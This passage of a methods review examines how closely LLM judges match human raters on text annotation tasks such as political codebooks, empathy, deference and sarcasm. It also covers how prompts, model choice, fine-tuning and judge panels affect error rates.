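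### A clearer codebook helped both

If people and models disagree because the instructions are vague, better instructions should help both. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on the question about Cold War advice by having the coders and models label the same 100 texts again with a revised codebook. Alpha among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. It also rose between the coders and most of the recent models, several of which reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse, perhaps because small models struggle with longer instructions.

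Practice may explain part of the coders' improvement, since they had seen the texts before and one of them had written the new codebook. Crowd workers provide a cleaner comparison. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 of them and gave each worker 20 texts on one randomly chosen question. Separate groups used the old and new versions of this codebook. Alpha within the groups was 0.05 with the old version and 0.36 with the new one. The workers' agreement with the three coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be due to chance.

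It is less clear what made the new codebook better. The appendix prints nearly the same definition and rules for both versions, and the main visible addition is four sample texts with their correct labels. The result also comes from a single question, so it doesn't show that most codebooks could be improved this much.

### Objections to the test

The design removes most of the advantages people are supposed to have over an automated judge. A coder who knew a speaker's history or the customs of a parliament was meant to ignore that knowledge and apply the codebook. The results therefore show only that recent models can apply written rules to a text about as well as a careful person can. A manager who was at the stadium, or a psychologist who has treated similar patients, might still notice things that the models miss.

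To find out whether expertise would change the result, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists with PhDs. Two labelled texts on whether UN speeches treat climate change as a security threat, and three labelled the World Bank loan conditions. For each question they received the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. The table shows how often two raters chose the same label:

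| Raters compared | Texts the models agreed on | Texts that split the models |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| A specialist and one of the three coders | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| A specialist and a model | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| A specialist and a crowd worker | 68.3% | 65.8% |

On the texts that split the models, the specialists agreed with one another only slightly more often than if they had tossed coins. Their knowledge evidently didn't settle how to apply the codebook. But each column covers only 20 texts, and the specialists had to use the same codebook as everyone else, without being asked what they would have concluded without it.

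The table also complicates any claim that "people" catch what judges miss. On the clear texts, the models' ratings were much closer to the specialists' than the crowd workers' were, so a judge that fails to match crowd ratings may sometimes be more accurate than the crowd.

Another objection is that Nakamura and colleagues, who did the coding themselves, had a stake in the outcome. But earlier coders had answered the same yes-or-no question in three of the original studies, and Nakamura and colleagues found that they disagreed with those coders' labels no more than with one another. They accept that a team with proper training and practice would probably agree more than they did. The models might fall short of that higher standard.

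Yes-or-no labels also leave little room for nuance, and a model can choose the right one for a poor reason. Nakamura and colleagues partly addressed this by adding three datasets with the original researchers' codebooks. One uses the 12-category codebook on political violence in Pakistan that small models applied poorly in Halterman and Keith's study. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original labels with alphas of 0.64 and 0.67, compared with an average of 0.46 for the three coders. Much of the earlier trouble with this codebook therefore probably came from using small models, although the newer models' training data may have included the 2015 dataset.

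The choice of questions is a bigger limitation for studying subtle meaning. Many concern a text's topic, such as taxes or gun control, rather than what a speaker implies. Emotive rhetoric comes closer to implied feeling, but the coders agreed on it no more than expected by chance, so there was no shared human reading for the models to miss.

### Empathy and deference

Experts do agree on some subtler qualities. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They used 21 rating questions, with three to nine for each conversation. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in ratings more than small ones. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts,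 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between crowd workers and the experts.

This comparison slightly favors the judge, as in Ivey and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4, because Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings. Still, much like the models in the political study, Gemini tended to do well on questions where the experts agreed and badly where they didn't (correlation 0.67).

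On three of the 21 questions, however, Gemini agreed with the experts less than any two experts agreed with each other:

| Question | Pairs of experts | Gemini with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Did the supporter dismiss their partner's emotions? | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Did the responses show an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Were the responses appropriate and on topic? | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.23 |

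Each figure comes from only 50 conversations, and with 21 questions a few low values could arise by chance. On six other questions, Gemini agreed with the experts more than any two experts agreed with each other. Still, dismissal is a plausible weak point because it is often implicit. The experts judged the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Four crowd workers each gave this reply a different label, and one thought it validated the person's emotions.

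Even when experts agree on a reply, their reading may not match how it felt to the person who received it. On six questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. These agreed more with the crowd workers' ratings (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the support seekers and crowd workers may both have rated generously, which would make their scores similar without any deeper agreement.

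Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, provides a similar comparison for how chatbots behave. Lay people rated 300 responses from 25 models on five traits, with about three people per response. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same responses, though none of them rated models from its own company. The first two columns of figures are intraclass correlations, and the last column correlates each model's average scores:

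| Trait | People with one another | People and judges, single responses | People and judges, model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (caution, refusals) | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference (staying in scope, withholding judgment) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

For single responses, the ordinary correlation between people and judges ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. People also agreed less with one another about deference, and so did the judges. To see whether this explains the difference, we can estimate the highest correlation that such unreliable ratings allow:

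highest possible correlation = √(reliability of people's ratings × reliability of judges' ratings)

For guardedness, the people's average ratings had a reliability of 0.43, and the average of three judges had a reliability of about 0.93, inferred from the judges' figures. These reliabilities limit the correlation between people and judges to about 0.63, close to the observed 0.60. For deference, the reliabilities are 0.20 and about 0.57, so the limit is 0.34, and the observed correlation of 0.14 is less than half of that.

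Noise in the ratings can therefore explain almost all of the shortfall for guardedness but not for deference. These estimates are rough because few people rated each response, but they fit Contreras's suggestion that what counts as deferring depends on unstated conversational norms, which people and judges may not share.

The same correction weakens one of the study's apparent findings against judges. Judges' average verbosity ratings for the 25 models correlated at 0.87 with the length of the models' responses, while people's correlated at only 0.44. Contreras takes this as evidence that judges mostly go by length. But the people's averages had a reliability of only 0.31, so their correlation with any measure could hardly have exceeded √0.31, or 0.56. With more raters per response, people's average ratings might have correlated with length almost as strongly as the judges' did.

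### Telling an error from an ambiguous item

A rater who thinks two answers are reasonable usually has to pick one anyway. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish this source of disagreement from real differences in interpretation and from lapses of attention. They recommend letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, and call the marked answers a response set.

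Forcing raters and judges to pick one label can make the better judge score worse. Suppose everyone who reads a comment thinks both "complaint" and "not a complaint" are reasonable, but 90% choose "not a complaint" when they have to pick. One automated judge also rates both labels as reasonable, but picks "complaint". Another rates only "not a complaint" as reasonable and picks that. A test based on these forced choices marks the first judge wrong and the second right, even though the first matches the raters on which labels are reasonable.

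The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, in experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement can select one that performs up to 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets.

Response sets show that an item has several defensible answers, but not why. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous items, which lack the context needed to work out what the speaker meant, from vague ones, which depend on a poorly defined concept. More context can resolve ambiguity, and a better rubric can resolve vagueness.

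Here is an invented case. Five people and a judge read three comments from a stadium survey, without any other information, and mark each visitor as satisfied, dissatisfied or possibly either:

| Comment | Five people | Judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Loved waiting forty minutes for a hot dog." | 5 dissatisfied | Satisfied | The judge misread the sarcasm |
| "We'll be talking about that game for years." | 1 satisfied, 1 dissatisfied, 3 either | Satisfied | Ambiguous, because the result of the game is missing |
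| "Great game, but parking cost $40." | 2 satisfied, 1 dissatisfied, 2 either | Dissatisfied | Vague, because the rubric doesn't say whether parking counts |

A test that treats the majority of forced choices as correct might mark the judge wrong on all three, but only the first is good evidence of an error. People can agree on a wrong reading, so even for the first, the survey team should have another person compare the two labels without knowing which came from the judge.

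For the other two comments, the team can supply the missing information, namely that the home team lost by twelve runs and that the score covers the whole visit, including parking. The people and the judge then rate both comments again. If the people now agree and the judge agrees with them, the original disagreement came from information missing in the item or the rubric. If the people agree but the judge keeps a label they reject, the judge has failed to use the new information. If the people are still divided, there is no single correct label for the judge to match.

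### Using disagreement between models to choose texts for review

Few teams can pay five people to rate every comment, but they can have several models label all of them cheaply and send the contested ones to people. The political study supports this approach. Nakamura and colleagues measured how divided the 13 models were on each text with

disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that answered "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. The average was about 0.08 on texts where the coders were unanimous and about 0.25 on texts that divided them, which is roughly what a vote of 11 to 2 would give.

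Running one model several times is a less dependable way to find difficult texts. Over ten runs, GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts the coders disagreed on and 11% of those they agreed on. Gemma 3 27B did so on only 2% and 1%, so its label changes barely distinguished the two groups.

Reviewing only the texts on which models disagree misses mistakes that the models share. If a team had used any of the 48 ContentBench models that took the same mock praise as sincere, those models would have agreed perfectly and nobody would have reviewed the post. People should therefore also check a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

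Nakamura and colleagues similarly use a random sample to estimate how many texts are ambiguous. Suppose the models disagree on 100 of 1,000 comments, and those 100 are flagged as ambiguous. People then check a random 100 of the 1,000 comments and find 14 ambiguous ones, although only 10 in that sample had been flagged. The team would raise its estimate of the ambiguous share from 10% to 14%.

An analysis could report a range instead of forcing every comment into a category. If 300 of 1,000 comments about a food stand are clearly complaints and another 140 could fairly be read either way, the complaint rate is between 30% and 44%. If the range for a second stand is 38% to 50%, the ranges overlap, so the ratings can't show which stand has the higher complaint rate, however confidently a judge labels each comment.

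## Do better prompts or different judge models reduce the errors?

Rewriting the prompt or changing the model has reduced errors in many tests, but by very different amounts. The largest gains came from replacing a small model with a more capable one and from training a model on thousands of coded answers. Adding definitions to the prompt usually helped. Examples and step-by-step reasoning helped on some texts but increased errors on others. Personas made little difference overall, and a panel of judges can't correct mistakes that its members share. Most of these tests used fairly plain text, so they are weaker evidence about sarcasm or implied feeling.

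### 120 versions of an automated judge

Vaugrante and Hagendorff published an unusually thorough comparison in October 2026. For each rating task, they combined three prompts, four rating scales and ten models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The resulting 120 judges rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity.

The shortest prompt gave only the task and the scale. The medium one added fuller instructions and three examples. The longest described every point on the scale and added scoring principles, more examples and a procedure for reasoning step by step. In the table, "error" is the average distance between a judge's rating of a sentence and the average human rating of that sentence. "Bias" is the distance between the judge's average rating and the average human rating across all sentences. Both are in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

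| Prompt | Sentiment: alpha with people | Toxicity: alpha with people | Toxicity: error | Toxicity: bias | Toxicity: bias without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.96 | 0.910 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Medium | 0.96 | 0.916 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Long | 0.96 | 0.941 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The long prompt clearly helped with toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute most of the gain to one badly chosen scale, which ran from −3 to 3 and led the models to rate toxicity too high unless the prompt explained the scale. That fits the bias figures, which barely improve once this scale is left out. It fits the errors on individual sentences less well, because changing the prompt changed the average error by 0.12 points with all four scales and still by 0.10 points without this one. The long prompt added several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them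 helped.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model matters most. Their own figures for the rating tasks are less clear. These are the average changes, in points, when only one choice varied:

| What changed | Sentiment bias | Sentiment error | Toxicity bias | Toxicity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

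The model had the largest effect only on sentiment bias. The paper also reports that changing the model reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of cases, compared with 38% to 53% for the other two choices. The 83% matches 10 of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, so it probably means that in those ten, at least one model rated too high and at least one too low. That is much more likely among ten models than among three prompts. The 83% can't be a share of pairs of models, because at most 25 of the 45 pairs (56%) can have opposite biases. The exam-marking task supports the conclusion better, since switching models changed accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average and switching prompts by 0.4.

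No model was always best. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five different models came first on sentiment and six on toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first on toxicity four times and ninth twice. On sentiment, though, the models' average errors ranged only from 0.34 to 0.41 points, so much of the change in ranking was between models with nearly equal errors.

Finer scales also gave smaller errors, 0.44 points on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales compared with 0.55 on the two seven-point scales. Rounding explains some of the difference. If people's ratings of a sentence average 4.6, a judge that can only answer in whole numbers will be off by at least 0.4.

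### Why these sentences are a poor test of subtlety

Grok 4.1, another language model, wrote all the items, and each is only a sentence or two long. One harmless example in the toxicity prompt reads, "A gentle rain taps on the window. The room feels cozy and warm." Sentences like this have no known speaker, no earlier conversation and no specialist terms, so judges can't make most of the errors they make on interviews or expert advice.

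There was also almost no room for a better prompt to improve the sentiment ratings. Individual raters agreed with an alpha of 0.86, and the average of ten such raters has a reliability of about

10 × 0.86 / (1 + 9 × 0.86) ≈ 0.98

The judges had already reached 0.96 with the shortest prompt. Changing the prompt made no difference here, but it might on comments that half the judges misread.

The sentences weren't trivial to rate, however. VADER, an older program that scores text using a list of emotional words, missed people's sentiment ratings by 1.18 points on average, while the language models missed by 0.37. So the models were doing more than counting positive and negative words.

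Toxicity is the more relevant task, because people agreed on it less (alpha 0.68) and the design of the judge mattered more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff infer that design choices matter more as a task becomes more subjective. If so, prompts could matter a lot for sarcasm. But two tasks are too few to establish a trend, particularly when one odd scale caused part of the difference.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

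*GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) makes the strongest claim that prompt wording hardly matters. The paper introduces software that uses OpenAI's models to rate texts on qualities such as how populist a speech is, and two of the three researchers worked at OpenAI. According to Hong and colleagues, Asirvatham and colleagues tried 100 wordings of one rating task, from a 32-word telegraphic instruction to 563 words of Shakespearean prose, and the correlations hardly changed.

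In *Prompt Selection Matters*, Abraham, Arnal and Marie (2025) found larger effects with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had the model write eight versions of a plain instruction and tested each on 400 human-labelled texts. They kept the best two, had the model reword each of those three times, and repeated the process for 15 rounds. For hate speech in tweets, this raised accuracy on the remaining texts from 57.0% to 62.5%. The winning prompt differed little from the original, beginning with "Check for hate speech in the following message" instead of asking the model to classify the message.

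The newer models may be steadier, but the two studies also measured different things. Correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall. If one prompt gives four stadium comments 20, 40, 60 and 80 and another gives them 30, 50, 70 and 90, the two sets correlate perfectly. But a manager who counts anything above 45 as "satisfied" will find two satisfied visitors with the first prompt and three with the second. A prompt that makes the judge slightly stricter can therefore change many labels without changing the correlation.

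Small changes in labels can also matter a lot when a researcher is looking for a small effect. *Large Language Model Hacking*, which covers 37 labelling tasks and 18 models, reports that paraphrasing a prompt can change a study's findings.

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into prompts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls prompt design "often the most consequential decision", whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts. The advice conflicts less if "prompt design" includes deciding what the categories mean. Asirvatham and colleagues claim only that a judge's output is stable across prompts that mean the same thing, and they expect it to change when a definition changes.

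### Definitions and examples

Abraham and colleagues also compared five hand-written prompts, and their design makes it possible to separate the changes. One prompt was minimal, and another added an explanation of the task and its categories. The other three kept the explanation and added either a few labelled examples, an instruction to reason first, or a role such as political analyst. The table shows the percentage of tweets that GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled correctly on four of their seven tasks:

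| Prompt | Hate speech | Emotion | Sentiment | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 57.0 | 78.7 | 60.5 | 71.4 |
| Explanation | 62.7 | 79.5 | 68.3 | 80.1 |
| Explanation and examples | 61.3 | 76.9 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| Explanation and reasoning | 65.2 | 79.0 | 63.3 | 72.9 |
| Explanation and role | 64.7 | 79.7 | 68.3 | 80.6 |

The explanation helped on all four tasks, though its 0.8-point gain on emotion is within the margin of error. Adding examples then raised accuracy on sentiment by 2.3 points and lowered it on offensive language by 7.2.

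GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and the tasks were not especially subtle. Abraham and colleagues write that none of the tasks would seriously challenge a well-informed person. But the emotion labels overlap, since a tweet can be both joyful and optimistic, and no prompt could fix that.

A survey study gives a similar picture for somewhat newer models. von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses*, had three models sort 5,072 short answers to the question of why people take part in a survey. There were 22 categories, such as curiosity, dutifulness and helping science. Two survey researchers had coded the answers independently and agreed closely (kappa 0.91). The scores are F1, averaged so that rare categories count as much as common ones:

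| Prompt | GPT-4o | Mistral NeMo | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Names and descriptions | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Names and one example per category | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Category descriptions and examples helped the weaker models most. They added little for GPT-4o, which could apparently infer what most of the categories meant from their names. For a few categories, descriptions made the results worse.

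The measured gain from examples may be slightly too high because the 22 examples came from the dataset, and von der Heyde and colleagues left them in when they scored the models. The effect is negligible across all 5,072 answers, but in a category with very few answers, a single answer the model has already seen labelled could raise F1 noticeably.

A definition helps most when the category's name is misleading or vague and the judge applies the definition. A clearer codebook for Cold War advice helped most of the recent models, but small models often relied on the category names even when they had the definitions. Examples seem to help when a model doesn't make a distinction by itself. LLaMA 2, for instance, flagged far fewer friendly uses of reclaimed slurs after seeing four explained examples.

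### Reasoning, decision rules and personas

Abraham and colleagues found that asking the model to reason before answering raised scores by 2.5 points on hate speech but lowered them by 5.0 on sentiment and 7.2 on offensive language. They don't explain why. The reasoning may have led the model to find too much offence or too little, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

The models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested all reason before answering, but reducing the amount of reasoning barely changed their accuracy on exam marking, which was 96.5% at the default setting and 96.4% with less reasoning. However, the judges were given the verified answer and mostly had to decide whether two answers matched. More reasoning may help when the decision is hard, as it seemed to when Claude Fable 5 predicted which research proposals experts would prefer.

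*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (November 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did best on one set of political texts when the prompt included both reasoning and examples. The result doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the examples or the model.

Decision rules specify how a judge model should weigh the evidence in a text. Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 such rules for rating baseball fans' comments, including one against over-penalising a minor complaint. The rules raised the share of ratings within one point of the fan's own by about two percentage points. Hong and colleagues argue that such rules work because they change how the model weighs the evidence, whereas rewording changes only how the prompt sounds. A two-point gain is weak support for that distinction, especially as the rules mostly pushed the ratings up.

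The long exam-marking prompt shows more clearly how rules can exchange one error for another. It instructed the judges to reject a response for a single critical error or one missing part. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts (600 answers, ten models, two reasoning settings):

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 330 | 76 | 406 |
| Long | 249 | 226 | 475 |

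Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.6% to 96.0%, but the judges became much stricter. A survey team that added the rule "watch for sarcasm" could see the same pattern, with the judge recognising more of the sarcastic comments but misreading more of the sincere ones. The team would have to count both kinds of error to know whether the rule had helped.

Giving the model a persona has had little effect. Telling GPT-3.5 to act as a political analyst changed its accuracy by 0 to 2 points. Telling GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist raised its agreement with those experts by only 4 points. A job title doesn't supply the facts or standards an expert would use, so it can help only if the model has already learned them but wouldn't apply them without the prompt.

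### Larger, newer and specially trained models

Replacing a very small model can help more than any change to the prompt. In the German survey, GPT-4o scored 0.67 when given only category names, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.52 with examples. The difference was even larger for obvious sarcasm, which small models often missed almost entirely.

Size matters less once a model is capable enough. Asirvatham and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with human ratings of formality, politeness and the state of democracy in different countries. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.78 for formality, 0.55 for politeness and about 0.71 for democracy. The much smaller GPT-5 mini did nearly as well, and GPT-5 nano was further behind. GPT-5 mini also beat the larger but older GPT-4o across more than 1,000 yes-or-no labelling tasks from over 300 datasets, which Asirvatham and colleagues attribute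 to GPT-5 mini's reasoning ability.

Politeness is the closest of these to subtle meaning, because polite wording can carry a rude message. GPT-5's correlation was only 0.55, but individual people matched the average of the other raters less well than it did. Much of the remaining gap is therefore probably disagreement that also exists among people.

Across the 1,000 tasks, the best models had a median accuracy of about 85%, but on the worst tenth of tasks accuracy was around 50% or lower, which may be no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Some of those tasks may have had bad labels or unclear instructions, because GPT-5 inferred what the labels meant from each dataset. Even so, a high median doesn't help a researcher whose question falls in that tenth.

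Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 at predicting baseball fans' ratings, though the prompt was based on GPT-4.1's errors. In the toxicity task, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the small models, had the lowest average error, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest.

Tests of 2026 models on subtler material had mixed results. GPT-5.6-sol followed changes of feeling in Chinese fiction better than most individual readers, but Claude Haiku 5.5 called far too many news comments toxic, and most models couldn't predict which research proposals experts would prefer. These tests used different texts and standards, so they can't show how much a newer model would reduce any one kind of error.

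Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on labelled examples, gave the best result in the German survey. Von der Heyde and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 4,048 coded answers and tested it on the other 1,024. Its F1 rose from 0.71 with examples in the prompt to 0.87 with fine-tuning.

About half of that gain came from three of the 22 categories: "no reason", "other" and "other survey characteristics". GPT-4o scored between 0.15 and 0.18 on these with examples, and between 0.69 and 0.93 after training. On the remaining 19 categories, the average rose from 0.80 to 0.88.

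The "no reason" category covers "don't know" and entries such as "???". Before training, GPT-4o gave no valid category for over 60% of the answers that belonged there. Training taught it the coders' convention for these answers, which is useful but has little to do with detecting implied meaning. One more sentence in the prompt could probably fix some of these cases.

Training also needs many labels that people agree on. These coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. A model trained on 4,000 sarcasm ratings from people who barely agree with one another would learn partly from the noise in their ratings.

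### How the choice of model changes published results

Researchers often label texts to compare groups or estimate an effect, so Eddie Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the model would change the findings. They had language models relabel the texts from 14 published political science studies and reran the original analyses. The models' labels agreed poorly with the original ones. Hong and colleagues report only moderate agreement between models, with alphas from 0.16 to 0.69 for different pairs, though larger models did better.

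The new labels often changed the studies' conclusions. An online summary, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, counts any change in an estimate's sign or statistical significance as a changed conclusion. In some cases, the same prompt and data gave a strongly positive effect with one model and a strongly negative one with another.

A changed conclusion may still be correct, because the original labels came from people and earlier machine-learning programs, and both make mistakes. The 37% also includes both effects that lost statistical significance and effects that reversed, which is a much larger change. But when two models give opposite results on the same texts, at least one set of labels must be misleading.

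Testing the models for accuracy first may not prevent this. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models on two sets of difficult exam-style questions. Models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions, and even the best models disagreed on 16% to 38%. Two survey judges could likewise both judge 85% of comments correctly but disagree about which age group was unhappier, because one missed complaints from older visitors and the other missed complaints from younger ones.

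Researchers can also leave the judge as it is and correct the result. People label a random sample of the texts, and the researcher uses the judge's errors in that sample to adjust the overall estimate. For a simple average, the adjustment is

corrected average = judge's average over all texts + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

If a judge labels 30% of all comments as complaints, and people label six percentage points more of the sample as complaints than the judge did, the corrected rate is 36%. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* tested a more general version by simulating researchers who hand-label 10% or 20% of their texts. The corrected estimates came close to those from fully human-labelled data, whichever model did the labelling. They were also less precise, so a real effect could fail to reach statistical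 significance. The method corrects averages and comparisons, but comments outside the sample keep the judge's labels.

### When a panel helps

A panel of judges can reduce errors without any training. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of every possible group of three judges that used different models. Compared with a single judge, the average bias on a scale from 1 to 7 fell by 37% for sentiment (from 0.07 to about 0.04 points) and 35% for toxicity (from 0.16 to about 0.10 points).

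Those groups could also mix prompts and scales. When the three judges used the same prompt and scale but different models, the reduction was 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. Adding a second judge brought the largest improvement, and judges beyond the third added little.

Averaging works here because some models rate too high and others too low, so their biases partly cancel out. More generally, each judge's error on a text consists of a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. If the judges' own parts are independent, the average squared error of a panel of k judges is

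(shared error)² + (variance of the judges' own errors) / k

A larger panel reduces only the errors that differ from judge to judge. If a mildly annoyed comment deserves a 3 and three judges give it 2, 3 and 4, their average is correct. But if a sarcastic comment deserves a 1 and the judges give it 5, 5 and 4 because they take its praise literally, the average is 4.7, and adding more judges that misread it the same way won't help.

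Taking a vote can even make things worse. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, and err independently, reach a correct majority 90% of the time. But if each recognises only 40% of sarcastic comments, a majority will recognise

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 ≈ 35%

So a panel that improves overall accuracy can still find less of the sarcasm than one of its members working alone.

Several of these studies contain signs of shared errors. The baseball predictions were too low on average in all four set-ups, by between 0.83 and 1.18 points. Averaging the four would give predictions 1.02 points too low, worse than the best set-up alone. In the German survey, GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral were all weakest on the same three categories.

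The toxicity ratings fit the same pattern. The judges agreed with one another (alpha of 0.96) more than they did with people (about 0.92 on average). If each judge had differed from people in its own way, two judges should have agreed with each other less than either did with people. Noise in the human ratings can't explain much of the gap, because an average over 15 raters has a reliability of about 0.97. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report how the panels affected average bias, but not how they affected the ratings of individual sentences, where a shared misreading would show up.

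Panels are most useful when their members have different weaknesses. In the exam-marking task, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 214 errors, and in about 208 of them it accepted a wrong answer. It may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them, or it may just be lenient. In either case, two stricter models from other companies could have outvoted it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also cite a 2024 experiment by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller, varied models matched human judgments better than a single judge did, and cost less.

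Yang found that models agree with the original labels more on tasks where they also agree with one another. A team could run several models on a few hundred comments to see whether a task suits automated judging. This wouldn't reveal a type of comment that every model misreads, so the sample people check should include enough of the rare and difficult kinds to measure errors on them separately.

### Measured effects and the texts behind them

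The table lists the main changes with their measured effects. The figures use different measures and can't be ranked against one another.

| Change | Measured effect | Text tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording with the same meaning | Little change in correlations over 100 wordings (Asirvatham and colleagues); accuracy from 57.0% to 62.5% after automatic rewording (Abraham and colleagues) | An attribute-rating task; tweets checked for hate speech |
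| Definitions | Accuracy up 0.8 to 8.7 points (Abraham and colleagues); F1 up 0.02 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Mistral NeMo (von der Heyde and colleagues) | Tweets; short German survey answers |
| Examples | Accuracy between 7.2 points lower and 2.3 higher (Abraham and colleagues); F1 up 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for the two smaller models (von der Heyde and colleagues) | Tweets; short German survey answers |
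| Step-by-step reasoning | Accuracy between 7.2 points lower and 2.5 higher (Abraham and colleagues) | Tweets |
| Decision rules | Ratings within one point up from 67% to 69% (Hong and colleagues) | Baseball fans' comments, often mixed or without emotional words |
| Persona | Accuracy up 0 to 2 points (Abraham and colleagues); agreement with experts up 4 points (Szymanski and colleagues) | Tweets; dietary and mental health advice |
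| Long prompt combining several changes | Alpha from 0.910 to 0.941 for toxicity, unchanged for sentiment (Vaugrante and Hagendorff) | Machine-written items of one or two sentences |
| Larger model | Sarcasm recognised up from 1% to 97% between Gemma 3 4B and 27B (Haman) | Machine-written posts with clear sarcasm |
| Newer model | Ratings within one point down from 69% to 67% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 (Hong and colleagues) | Baseball fans' comments |
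| Fine-tuning | F1 from 0.71 to 0.87, about half of it from three categories (von der Heyde and colleagues) | Short German survey answers |
| Panel of three models | Average bias down 35% to 37% (Vaugrante and Hagendorff) | Machine-written items of one or two sentences |
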